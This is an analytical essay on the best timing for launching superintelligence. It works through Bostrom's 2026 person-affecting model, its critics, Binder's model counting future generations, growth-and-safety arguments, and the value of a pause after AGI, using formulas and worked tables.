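Jones's planner gives some weight to people not yet born, and counts income as well as survival. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom counts only people already alive. He first looks for the launch date that gives them the most years of life on average.

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people who refuse to play Russian roulette stay safe, whereas people who refuse superintelligence still die of something else within a few decades. He compares the choice instead to that of a heart patient considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of dying that day, but success brings many more years in better health. The right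 decision depends on factors that all have counterparts in the model: the patient's attitude to risk, how much they care about distant years, how much better life would be after surgery, and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

The model treats the launch as a single event, although real systems might spread gradually. It also leaves out considerations that Bostrom calls arcane, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether AI systems have moral status.

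### Launching now or never

The simplest version compares only two options, launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom estimates 1,400 years after a successful launch, assuming that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.

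If the launch has probability p of immediately killing everyone, it gives the average person (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years of life. This is more than 40 years as long as p is below 97 percent.

The limit stays high even if people would live much less than 1,400 years. If they could expect 200 more years, it would be 80 percent. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 they could otherwise expect, perhaps because it cured diseases without slowing ageing, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

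Better lives raise the limit again. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

p < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

If life after launch is twice as good, the limit for a gain of 20 years rises from 33 to 67 percent. If it is ten times as good, the limit is 93 percent.

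Here p covers only extinction, not a takeover that leaves people alive. Bostrom points out that people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the highest acceptable chance of misalignment could be above 97 percent, perhaps even 100 percent on his assumptions.

None of these limits is a reason to launch today, since waiting may be better still.

### The formula for the date

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

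t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where

- t* is the best delay in years
- p₀ is the probability that launching today would kill everyone
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007
- r is the rate of safety progress. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so 10 percent a year gives an r of 0.105

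If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

The formula balances what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. Waiting makes a successful launch more likely, but some people die before it happens. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The best time to launch is when the risk falls to this threshold, which is 18.6 percent if safety progress is 10 percent a year. An initial risk of 5 percent is already below the threshold, so it is best to launch now. An initial risk of 20 percent takes about 8 months to reach it, and an initial risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years.

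If the starting risk is 20 percent, launching now and waiting a year are about equally good. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18 percent, so people still alive then have an 82 percent chance of a good outcome instead of 80 percent. But about 2.5 percent of people in the model die during that year, so the average person's chance of reaching the good outcome is still almost exactly 80 percent. Even the best delay, 8 months, adds less than one year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years.

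In the next table, the initial risk stays at 20 percent and the rate of safety progress varies. The row for 25 percent progress is calculated with Bostrom's formula, since he does not list that rate.

| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Best delay at 20 percent initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None |
| 10 percent | 18.6 percent | 8 months |
| 25 percent | 7.8 percent | 3.3 years |
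| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years |

As the yearly rate of progress in reducing risk increases, the best delay first lengthens and then shortens. At 1 percent progress, a year of research lowers the risk only from 20 to 19.8 percent, which is not worth the deaths in the meantime. At 90 percent, a year lowers the risk to 2 percent, and there is soon little left for further delay to remove. The best delay is longest at about 25 percent, where each year removes a good deal of risk but leaves enough to make another year worthwhile.

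Disagreement about safety progress can therefore matter more than disagreement about risk. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year then corresponds to safety progress of about 2 percent a year, and the best choice under the formula is to launch at once. Gan's rate corresponds to about 65 percent a year, which makes the best delay about three years.

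A very long delay is best only if the initial risk is high and progress is slow. With an initial risk of 99 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best delay is 35.5 years. For a 95 percent risk at the same rate, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but this seems to be a mistake, since his formula gives 31.4.

### How many people die while waiting

The formula's death rate, 2.5 percent a year, is too high for short delays. At that rate, about 200 million people worldwide would die each year, more than three times the actual number.

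Bostrom gets his rate by assuming that everyone faces the same risk of death every year. This gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but puts too many deaths too early, because most people alive today are young enough to be decades from death.

Correcting the death rate changes the results substantially. The rate among people alive today is about 0.75 percent and will rise slowly as they age, so 0.8 percent is a reasonable figure for about the next ten years. With progress of 10 percent a year, the threshold falls from 18.6 to 6.4 percent, and the best delay for a 20 percent risk rises from 8 months to almost 11 years. With progress of 50 percent a year, that delay rises from 2.6 to 4.3 years. Launching now is still best for a 5 percent risk with 10 percent progress, and for a 20 percent risk with 1 percent progress.

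The original rate would be about right if, on top of ordinary deaths, there were a 1.7 percent chance each year of a disaster that killed everyone. Bostrom mentions war and engineered pathogens, but he derives the rate from life expectancy alone. His conclusion that the best delays are usually short, often less than ten years, is therefore weaker than it appears from his tables.

### What moves the date

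So far a year of life has counted the same whenever it comes. Bostrom also tries discount rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent, for people who care less about the distant future. At 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never therefore falls from 97 to 44 percent. The best launch date also moves later, because success offers less while an early death is almost as bad as before.

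The best launch date is earlier if life after launch would be better, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent safety progress, the risk threshold cannot rise above 34 percent, however good life after launch would be. Once the good outcome is valuable enough, the best date depends almost entirely on the chance of reaching it, and waiting still improves that chance when the risk is above 34 percent.

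A higher discount rate can also shorten the best delay if life after launch is much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is no better after launch, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life is twice as good.

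Extra years may also be worth less to people who already expect many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them on the spot, although the expected number of years is the same. To allow for this, Bostrom uses the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where x is a person's total years of life, adjusted for quality and discounted. He sets γ to 0.26, based on studies of how people value longer lives. Jones's γ measured how quickly extra income loses its value, so the two numbers are not comparable.

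The table adds these changes one at a time, with safety progress at 10 percent a year.

| Version of the model | Best delay at 20 percent risk | Best delay at 50 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3 percent discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

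In the last version, people launch at a risk of about 18 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second. The choice of version matters less if safety progress is fast. With progress of 50 percent a year, the best delay for a 20 percent risk is between 1.9 and 2.6 years in all four versions.

The value of γ implies more tolerance for risk than it might seem to. Leaving discounting aside, someone with a γ of 0.26 would reject a coin flip between death and twice their remaining life, but would accept one between death and 2.6 times their remaining life. For a healthy 40-year-old, that means accepting a 50 percent chance of dying today for an equal chance of about 60 extra years, which many people would surely refuse. The studies' questions concerned ordinary lifespans, so they are also weak evidence about how much anyone would value a ninth century of life.

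The lower death rate still lengthens the delays in these versions, but by less, because discounting already makes people impatient. If life after launch is twice as good, lowering the death rate to 0.8 percent raises the best delay from none to about 2 years for a 20 percent risk, and from 6.7 to almost 11 years for a 50 percent risk.

In later versions, Bostrom allows safety progress to speed up once AGI exists, and he adds safety tests. These changes lead him to favour a short pause after AGI is reached.

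### Who would want which date

The best launch date for each person depends on how many years they can expect to live. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and safety progress is 10 percent a year. Applied to one person at a time, the formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with ten expected years left and almost thirteen years for someone with sixty.

Even thirteen years may be too short for the younger person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the yearly death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so for many years waiting would add almost nothing to that person's risk of death.

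Health and wealth matter as well as age. Someone who is seriously ill may not live to see a safer launch. Someone who is poor or in constant pain has less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Bostrom concludes that, out of narrow self-interest, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

This affects the best date for society if benefits to the worst off count for more than equal benefits to others, a view known as prioritarianism. The people who gain most from an early launch then get extra weight, which moves the best date earlier. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their youth does not mean they can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years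 between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years of life is much smaller because of the difference in age.

It is less clear whether the old or the young are worse off. Old people could count as worse off because they have fewer years left, which favours an early launch, but young people could too because they have lived fewer years, which favours a later one. Bostrom argues against counting the years people have already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to the drug just because he has lived fewer years.

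Comparing whole lifespans treats these two patients equally. In rich countries, people now aged about 80 probably have the shortest expected lifespans, because centenarians have already lived longer and children will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to people with short lives would therefore favour the old over the young in these countries and make the best launch date earlier. In poor countries the effect is unclear, because many children die early.

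The best launch date would be much later if about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. Bostrom compares such a life to a cup that cannot hold any more. On this view, superintelligence offers less, since most of its benefit in the model comes from very long lives. The young would also have the most to lose from a failed launch, because they have not yet had their 70 years, while the old would have little to lose. Giving priority to the worst off would then favour the young and a longer delay.

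Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep living. The study is good evidence that life does not lose most of its value at 70, even for people in poor health. It does not show that the five-hundredth year would be worth as much as the fiftieth, but the best date does not depend on that, because a few extra decades in good health would be a large benefit.

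### Whether longer lives would really follow

The basic model leaves out the lag between launch and treatment, but including it changes the best launch date very little. With a 20 percent risk, 10 percent progress and Bostrom's death rate, a ten-year lag raises the best delay only from 8 to 9 months, because each month of delay still postpones the treatments by a month.

The size of the gain in lifespan matters much more. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the best delay in the same example is almost 11 years. But a short delay can be best even if superintelligence is unlikely to cure ageing. If there is a one-in-ten chance that people will live 1,400 more years and a nine-in-ten chance that they will live 60 more, the best delay is 2.6 years. This version of the model counts every year equally, so a small chance of a very long life has a large effect.

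Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because people would be less likely to die in those 50 years than they are in ten years now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main tables leave out a possibility that could lengthen the best delay by decades.

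A critic on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, raised cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die before the launch may still have a chance of a long life, so waiting does less harm. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would favour a later launch. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that current freezing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anybody signs up. Treatments for ageing would be easier to spread, though progress on them has been slow. He added that if people could become safe individually and collectively, a view that counts only existing people would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

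### Fates other than death and survival

Another LessWrong commenter objected that some outcomes are worse than death. For example, the powerful might align superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The basic model allows only for a long good life or immediate death.

Including such outcomes can greatly lower the acceptable risk. Suppose that in a tenth of catastrophes people live for 1,400 years in misery, and that a year of this is as bad as a normal year is good. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never then falls from 97 to 88 percent. If every catastrophe took this form, the limit would fall to 49 percent. Catastrophes that leave people alive and reasonably content would raise it instead. Nobody knows which kind is more likely, and this is a reason to distrust any limit above 90 percent.

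### What people want besides a long life

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people care about other things besides how long and how pleasantly they live. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He therefore thinks the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes, since a planner chooses the date of the operation.

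Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes, and says concern for children favours a later launch. But people also love their parents and grandparents, who may not live to see one. He suggests that these concerns roughly cancel out. That is plausible if people care equally about their older and younger relatives, but the younger ones have more to lose. A grandmother who dies before the launch loses the chance of a much longer life, while a grandchild who dies in a failed launch loses both that chance and the rest of an ordinary life.

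Bostrom responds to the wish for a world people understand by saying that most technology is already a mystery to most of its users, and that AI could explain things better. He says the wish that the world not end is a matter for a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he has not written and may never write.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom also thinks the model misrepresents what people want. He is 58, so narrow self-interest should make him want an earlier launch than most people do. But he expects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would not name even 1 percent, let alone 20 or 95 percent, and would think you were crazy for asking.

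Haggstrom is right that the model can favour launching immediately at a 95 percent risk, but only in its simplest version and only if safety research makes no progress. With a 3 percent discount rate, the same case favours never launching. But even the milder results, which favour launching at a risk of about 20 percent, would probably shock most people. A defender of the model could reply that people have not thought carefully about what they would gain. Haggstrom calls this reply paternalism, and says he does not favour paternalism when it brings a high chance that everyone dies.

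### Who should decide

Haggstrom also objects that the paper leaves out consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, which he considers too strict, but he thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

In answer to Kulveit, Bostrom separates what is in people's interests from who should decide. A surgeon can work out the risks of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to push it.

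This answers the objection that the analysis ignores the patient's right to choose, but it also exposes a weakness in the surgery analogy. A heart patient risks only his or her own life, while a launch puts everyone at risk at once, including healthy young people who would rather wait and people who never wanted to live for centuries. If people voted purely in their own interest, they might well choose a later date than the model's, because half of the world's people are younger than about 31, and the old and the sick, who lose most by waiting, are a minority.

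Kulveit and Haggstrom also criticize the paper for a motte-and-bailey argument, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim here is that the paper only works out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. But he also offers a practical summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

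### Counting only people who exist now

Oliver Habryka, another critic on LessWrong, objects to the paper's moral view, in which human extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Habryka thinks almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone lived happily until they died. He compares the paper's approach to advising someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others die as a result.

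Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He does not claim that the person-affecting view itself is correct. He also notes that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and often leave debts to later generations. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that many people give future generations less weight than Habryka does, but not that they give them none.

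Habryka also argues that earlier generations would have made terrible decisions by the same reasoning. Suppose that in 1300 an alchemist had offered an elixir with a 4 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 96 percent chance of killing everyone. People following the rule for launching now or never would have accepted it, and almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born. Bostrom's more elaborate versions of the rule would be less reckless, but they also give no weight to the people who would never exist.

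Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be good for humanity. How much this matters depends on what living people would have to give up for more safety. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then with the original death rate the best delay for them is 8 months, which lowers the risk to 18.6 percent. Waiting ten years instead would lower it to 7 percent, but they would lose about 9 percent of their expected years of life.

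## Why counting future generations favours longer delays

For someone who also counts future generations, a delay only postpones the good future that extinction would prevent. Bostrom compared the sizes of these two losses in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), more than twenty years before he calculated the best launch dates for superintelligence for people alive today.

His paper first estimates how many possible lives would be lost by delaying space settlement, which seems to favour speed. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If humanity could settle them all, and each supported 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. If people instead used the stars' energy to run computers that simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

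But these lives are a tiny share of all the lives the future could hold. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the good future lasts one billion, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, and a ten-million-year delay loses 1 percent. Bostrom therefore estimates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict.

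The argument depends on giving distant lives nearly full weight, but not on the exact number of stars. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a one-year delay reduces the future's value by about 1 percent, so cutting risk by one percentage point justifies only about a year's delay. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because it makes a person's wellbeing matter less merely for coming later.

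The 2003 paper already gave a different answer for people with a person-affecting view, who must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age.

### How long to wait

The figure of ten million years leaves out other disasters that could end humanity in the meantime, but Binder's 2021 model includes them. It assumes that an aligned superintelligence would permanently secure humanity's future and that a misaligned one would end it. The only goal is to maximise the chance of the good outcome.

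Let p₀ be the probability that a launch today ends humanity, r the rate of safety progress, and h the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Humanity must first survive a wait of t years and then survive the launch. The chance of surviving both is

(1 − p₀e^(−rt)) · e^(−ht)

Waiting longer raises the first factor and lowers the second. Call the remaining launch risk p. In a short period, research lowers p at a rate of r · p, while other disasters remove a share h of the remaining chance of success, 1 − p. The gain and loss are equal when r · p = h · (1 − p), so the best time to launch is when

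p = h / (r + h)

Suppose the initial risk is 20 percent, r is 0.05 (so about 5 percent of the remaining risk disappears each year) and the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 2 percent, which takes about 46 years. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of reaching the good outcome from 80 to almost 94 percent. Most of that gain comes in the first 20 years, which raise the chance to 91 percent.

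With the same initial risk and safety progress, Bostrom's 2026 formula for people alive today favours launching at once, as it does for any risk below 32 percent. The two formulas count different losses from waiting. Bostrom's counts everyone's ordinary deaths, at 2.5 percent of the living each year. After 46 years, most people who are now over 40 would be dead. Binder's counts only the 0.1 percent chance that humanity ends, because ordinary deaths do not stop later generations from reaching the good outcome.

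Part of this gap comes from a death rate that is too high for short delays (see the previous section), so the table also shows the best wait for living people with a more realistic death rate of 0.8 percent. The initial risk is 20 percent throughout, and the background extinction risk in the second column is 0.1 percent a year.

| Risk removed each year | Future generations count | Only living people count, 2.5 percent die each year | Only living people count, 0.8 percent die each year |
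|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 79 years | None | None |
| 5 percent | 46 years | None | 9 years |
| 10 percent | 29 years | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50 percent | 7 years | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 90 percent | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Whether to count future generations matters most when safety research is slow. If research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, counting them favours waiting 79 years, while leaving them out favours launching today. If it removes 90 percent each year, both views favour waiting between one and three years.

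The best wait also depends heavily on the background risk, and 0.1 percent is only an illustration. If the only other dangers were natural disasters, whose risk McAleese puts at about 0.0001 percent a year, the best wait in the example would be about 180 years. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, perhaps because of engineered pathogens or war, the best wait would be less than four years. Launching at once would be best only if the background risk were at least 1.25 percent a year, or about a 71 percent chance of extinction per century.

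People should therefore accept more risk from AI when the world is already more dangerous. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a related effect, in which a higher risk of extinction reduces what people gain from long-term investments, including those meant to prevent extinction, because they may never reach the future they are investing in. Governments may also consider the risk to their own country instead of the risk to humanity. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war destroying its country might launch a superintelligent AI at a risk of 17 percent, even if the right threshold for humanity is 2 percent.

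Counting future generations does not favour delay if the risk from AI is already very low. In the example, anyone who puts the initial risk below 2 percent should want to launch immediately. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the arguments that AI could cause human extinction also weaken the case for prioritising existential risks over problems such as poverty and global health.

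### Whether growth brings safety

The background risk is constant in Binder's example, but it may depend on how advanced and rich society is. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

Besides shortening the time spent at dangerous levels of technology, growth makes societies richer and, as in Jones's model, more willing to pay for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society consumes a share x of the most that its technology A would allow, and gives up the rest to reduce danger. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

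δ = k · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0

where k is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly the risk responds to technology and to consumption choices. At first, people consume everything they can and the risk rises with technology. Later they give up a growing share of possible consumption. If the value of extra income falls quickly enough (a curvature γ above 1), the risk eventually declines so fast that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. The paper calls this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

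In one of its examples, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and humanity's chance of long-run survival is 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the example with Binder's formula, a ten-year wait raises the chance of a good outcome by 7 points, from 80 to 87 percent. Both examples use assumed numbers, but they show that safety research can easily matter more than getting through a dangerous period sooner.

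The case for speed also depends on whether risk comes with time (state risk) or with progress (step risk). If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, the total risk of making a given amount of progress is proportional to speed^(ζ−1), as long as policy does not change. Pure state risk has a ζ of 0, and step risk as Gan counts it has a ζ of 1. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but if it is 1.5, perhaps because several experiments at once are harder to control, halving the speed lowers the total risk by 29 percent.

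Policy can change these results. Testing sewage for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, so it costs less per experiment if several run at once. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that under the best policy, faster progress lowers total risk in more cases, though not all.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns speeding up all technology together, whereas a pause on frontier AI would let vaccine research and much AI safety research continue. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything. Their argument is therefore a good reason to avoid a broad economic slowdown, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause limited to the most dangerous AI work. In the abstract of a newer version, from December 2025, they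 say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, but this does not settle whether AI capabilities are now growing too fast.

The argument that wealth brings safety also assumes that governments respond sensibly. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that fear of being conquered can make countries spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. Competition between the United States and China over AI fits this objection well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

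### Whether the danger would ever end

A very long future requires the danger to become very small and stay that way. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts with a model in which every century is worth the same amount and has the same risk of extinction. The expected future is worth four centuries if that risk is 20 percent, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

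Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of one century, whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is high, cutting it by a tenth is a larger reduction, but the future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. In this model, a high risk is therefore no reason to consider prevention astronomically valuable, though people who think humanity is in great danger often treat it as one.

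Prevention is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as 16 centuries of human existence. The value falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 1.6 if it lasts two but the later risk is 1 percent. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to put a lot of effort into surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

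He also questions whether wealth would end the danger. Like Chevalier, he expects countries to spend too little on safety. Some safety technologies are themselves dangerous. For example, a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Another objection is that Aschenbrenner's original model treats consumption as the source of the risk, when the real source is technology. This objection is weaker against the later version with Trammell, where technology raises the risk directly.

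In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) raises similar doubts about futures lasting a billion years. Humanity would need to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long. He adds that the population could shrink well below a billion, so there would be fewer future people even if humanity survived.

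These objections greatly weaken the claim that reducing existential risk is worth more than anything else, but they affect the best launch date less. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction per century forever, with or without superintelligence. It can then expect to last about 450 more years, so avoiding one percentage point of launch risk is worth at most about 4.5 years of delay, instead of ten million years. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about one point. Waiting is therefore still worthwhile, and the best wait is at least 31 years.

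Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger. Binder's model assumes it will. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a similar idea, that people can use aligned superintelligence to solve the other problems, as an objection to its own call for early preparation. If that is right, the future after a successful launch could be very long, and a careful launch would be very valuable. But this is a prediction about a technology nobody has built, and even an aligned system might serve a government that starts wars.

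### Acting without settling the moral question

A person-affecting view usually does not count future people, even though some people will be born whatever we choose. Bostrom's 2003 paper explains that almost any major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different policies lead to different people being born. No particular future person is then better or worse off because of the choice.

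Many people are unsure whether that is a good reason to ignore future generations. They could weigh each view by how likely they think it is to be right. If the future could contain a million times today's population, the impersonal view would then dominate even for someone who gave it only a 1 percent chance of being right. Some philosophers reject this kind of reasoning because it lets a very unlikely claim prevail whenever the stakes would be large enough if it were true. Others think pressing duties to living people come first, however many people may live in the future.

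Another approach is to compare chances instead of numbers of people. In the earlier example, with a 20 percent initial risk, safety progress of 5 percent and a death rate of 0.8 percent, humanity and the average living person both have an 80 percent chance of reaching the good outcome if the launch happens today. After a ten-year wait, humanity's chance is 87 percent and the average person's is 81 percent. After a twenty-year wait, the chances are 91 and 79 percent. Both views therefore favour waiting about nine years and conflict only after that. Someone who gives the two chances equal weight should wait about 19 years.

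This compromise depends on steady progress in safety research. If the research removed only 1 percent of the risk each year, even a short wait would slightly lower the average living person's chance, and the two views would conflict from the start.

### If the wait never ends

Humanity could also lose most of its potential by never building superintelligence. Bostrom defines existential risks to include anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become, even if nobody dies. On the impersonal view, a pause that became a permanent ban could therefore be almost as bad as extinction.

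Humanity might also go extinct during the ban. At a constant background risk of 0.1 percent a year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. In Binder's model, launching at some point is therefore better than never launching, even if the launch risk stays at 95 percent. This conclusion depends on the assumption that background risk stays constant, but a ban on superintelligence would not stop all other progress. Better vaccines or more stable relations between countries could make the world much safer over the centuries.

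Any chance that a pause becomes permanent should shorten the best wait. Suppose this chance is 0.5 percent for each year of waiting, and that a permanent ban is as bad as extinction. Adding this to the background risk of 0.1 percent cuts the best wait in the 46-year example to about 12 years, with a launch risk of 11 percent. A yearly chance of 1 percent cuts it to two years. A ban that later generations could lift would be less bad than extinction, so these waits would be too short. If later generations eventually lifted half of such bans and lost little by the delay, a 1 percent yearly chance would count as 0.5 percent, and the best wait would again be about 12 years.

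## When in development a pause buys the most safety

The calculations in the last two sections assume that research removes the same share of the risk every year. But research may be far more productive in some years than in others, so the timing of a pause could matter as much as its length. Pausing too early would leave researchers with only weak models to study, while waiting too long would expose the world to a dangerous system as they work.

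### Before and after AGI exists

Bostrom divides the time before an AGI's full deployment into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate wait after that. During Phase 1, safety researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know how the eventual AGI will be designed. In Phase 2 they have the AGI itself, so they can test it under controlled conditions, modify it and use it to help with their research.

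He therefore expects a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, which slows as researchers run out of easy problems. He splits the period into four parts:

- **Phase 2a** brings very fast progress for a few weeks or months, while researchers slowly raise the system's capabilities and look for failures.
- **Phase 2b** brings fast progress for about a year.
- **Phase 2c** brings progress at roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years.
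- **Phase 2d** brings very slow progress from then on, since what remains requires fundamental research or new kinds of AI.

An invented example shows why this pattern favours a short pause. The last two columns give the risk of launching at the end of each part, for a system whose risk is 20 or 50 percent at the start of Phase 2.

| Part | Length | Share of risk removed, as a yearly rate | Risk, starting at 20 percent | Risk, starting at 50 percent |
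|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 4 months | 95 percent | 7.4 percent | 18 percent |
| 2b | 1 year | 50 percent | 3.7 percent | 9.2 percent |
| 2c | 4 years | 10 percent | 2.4 percent | 6.0 percent |
| 2d | No limit | 1 percent | Falls very slowly | Falls very slowly |

If the risk starts at 20 percent and only living people count, the best pause is 16 months, to the end of Phase 2b. Another year would lower the risk by only 0.4 percentage points, while about 0.8 percent of people would die. The best pause is still 16 months at Bostrom's higher death rate of 2.5 percent a year. When progress was a constant 10 percent a year, the best pause was almost 11 years at the lower death rate and 8 months at the higher one.

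The pattern also shortens the best pause for people who count future generations. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, that pause is a little over five years in this example, compared with 29 years under constant 10 percent progress. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the death rate again affects the best pause for living people, which is 16 months at the higher death rate and nearly five years at the lower one.

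In Bostrom's own scenarios, which also include discounting and diminishing returns to extra years of life, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years. But he has no data on the four parts. If having the finished system doesn't speed up safety research, there is little case for a short pause at this point.

### Whether to hurry towards AGI

Bostrom would sometimes speed up Phase 1, because people die during those years too and the most productive research cannot start until AGI exists. In one of his cases, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from now. He thinks the length of Phase 1 is harder to change than that of Phase 2, because it depends mainly on technical difficulty and investment by competing companies.

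This advice is less robust than the advice to pause. Suppose the risk in the invented example is 50 percent today, and AGI either exists now or arrives in five years, during which research removes 10 percent of the risk a year. In both cases, developers pause for 16 months before launch. At Bostrom's death rate, the average living person has an 88 percent chance of reaching the good outcome with AGI today and an 81 percent chance with AGI in five years. At the more realistic death rate, the chance is about 90 percent either way. The slower route is better for humanity as a whole, because the five years of research lower the launch risk from 9 to 5 percent.

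In his model, Bostrom also treats a finished AGI as harmless until launch. He acknowledges that the world could become more dangerous around that time, for instance if specialised AI systems help people make biological weapons or rivalry over AI leads to war. He sees this as a reason to keep the pause short.

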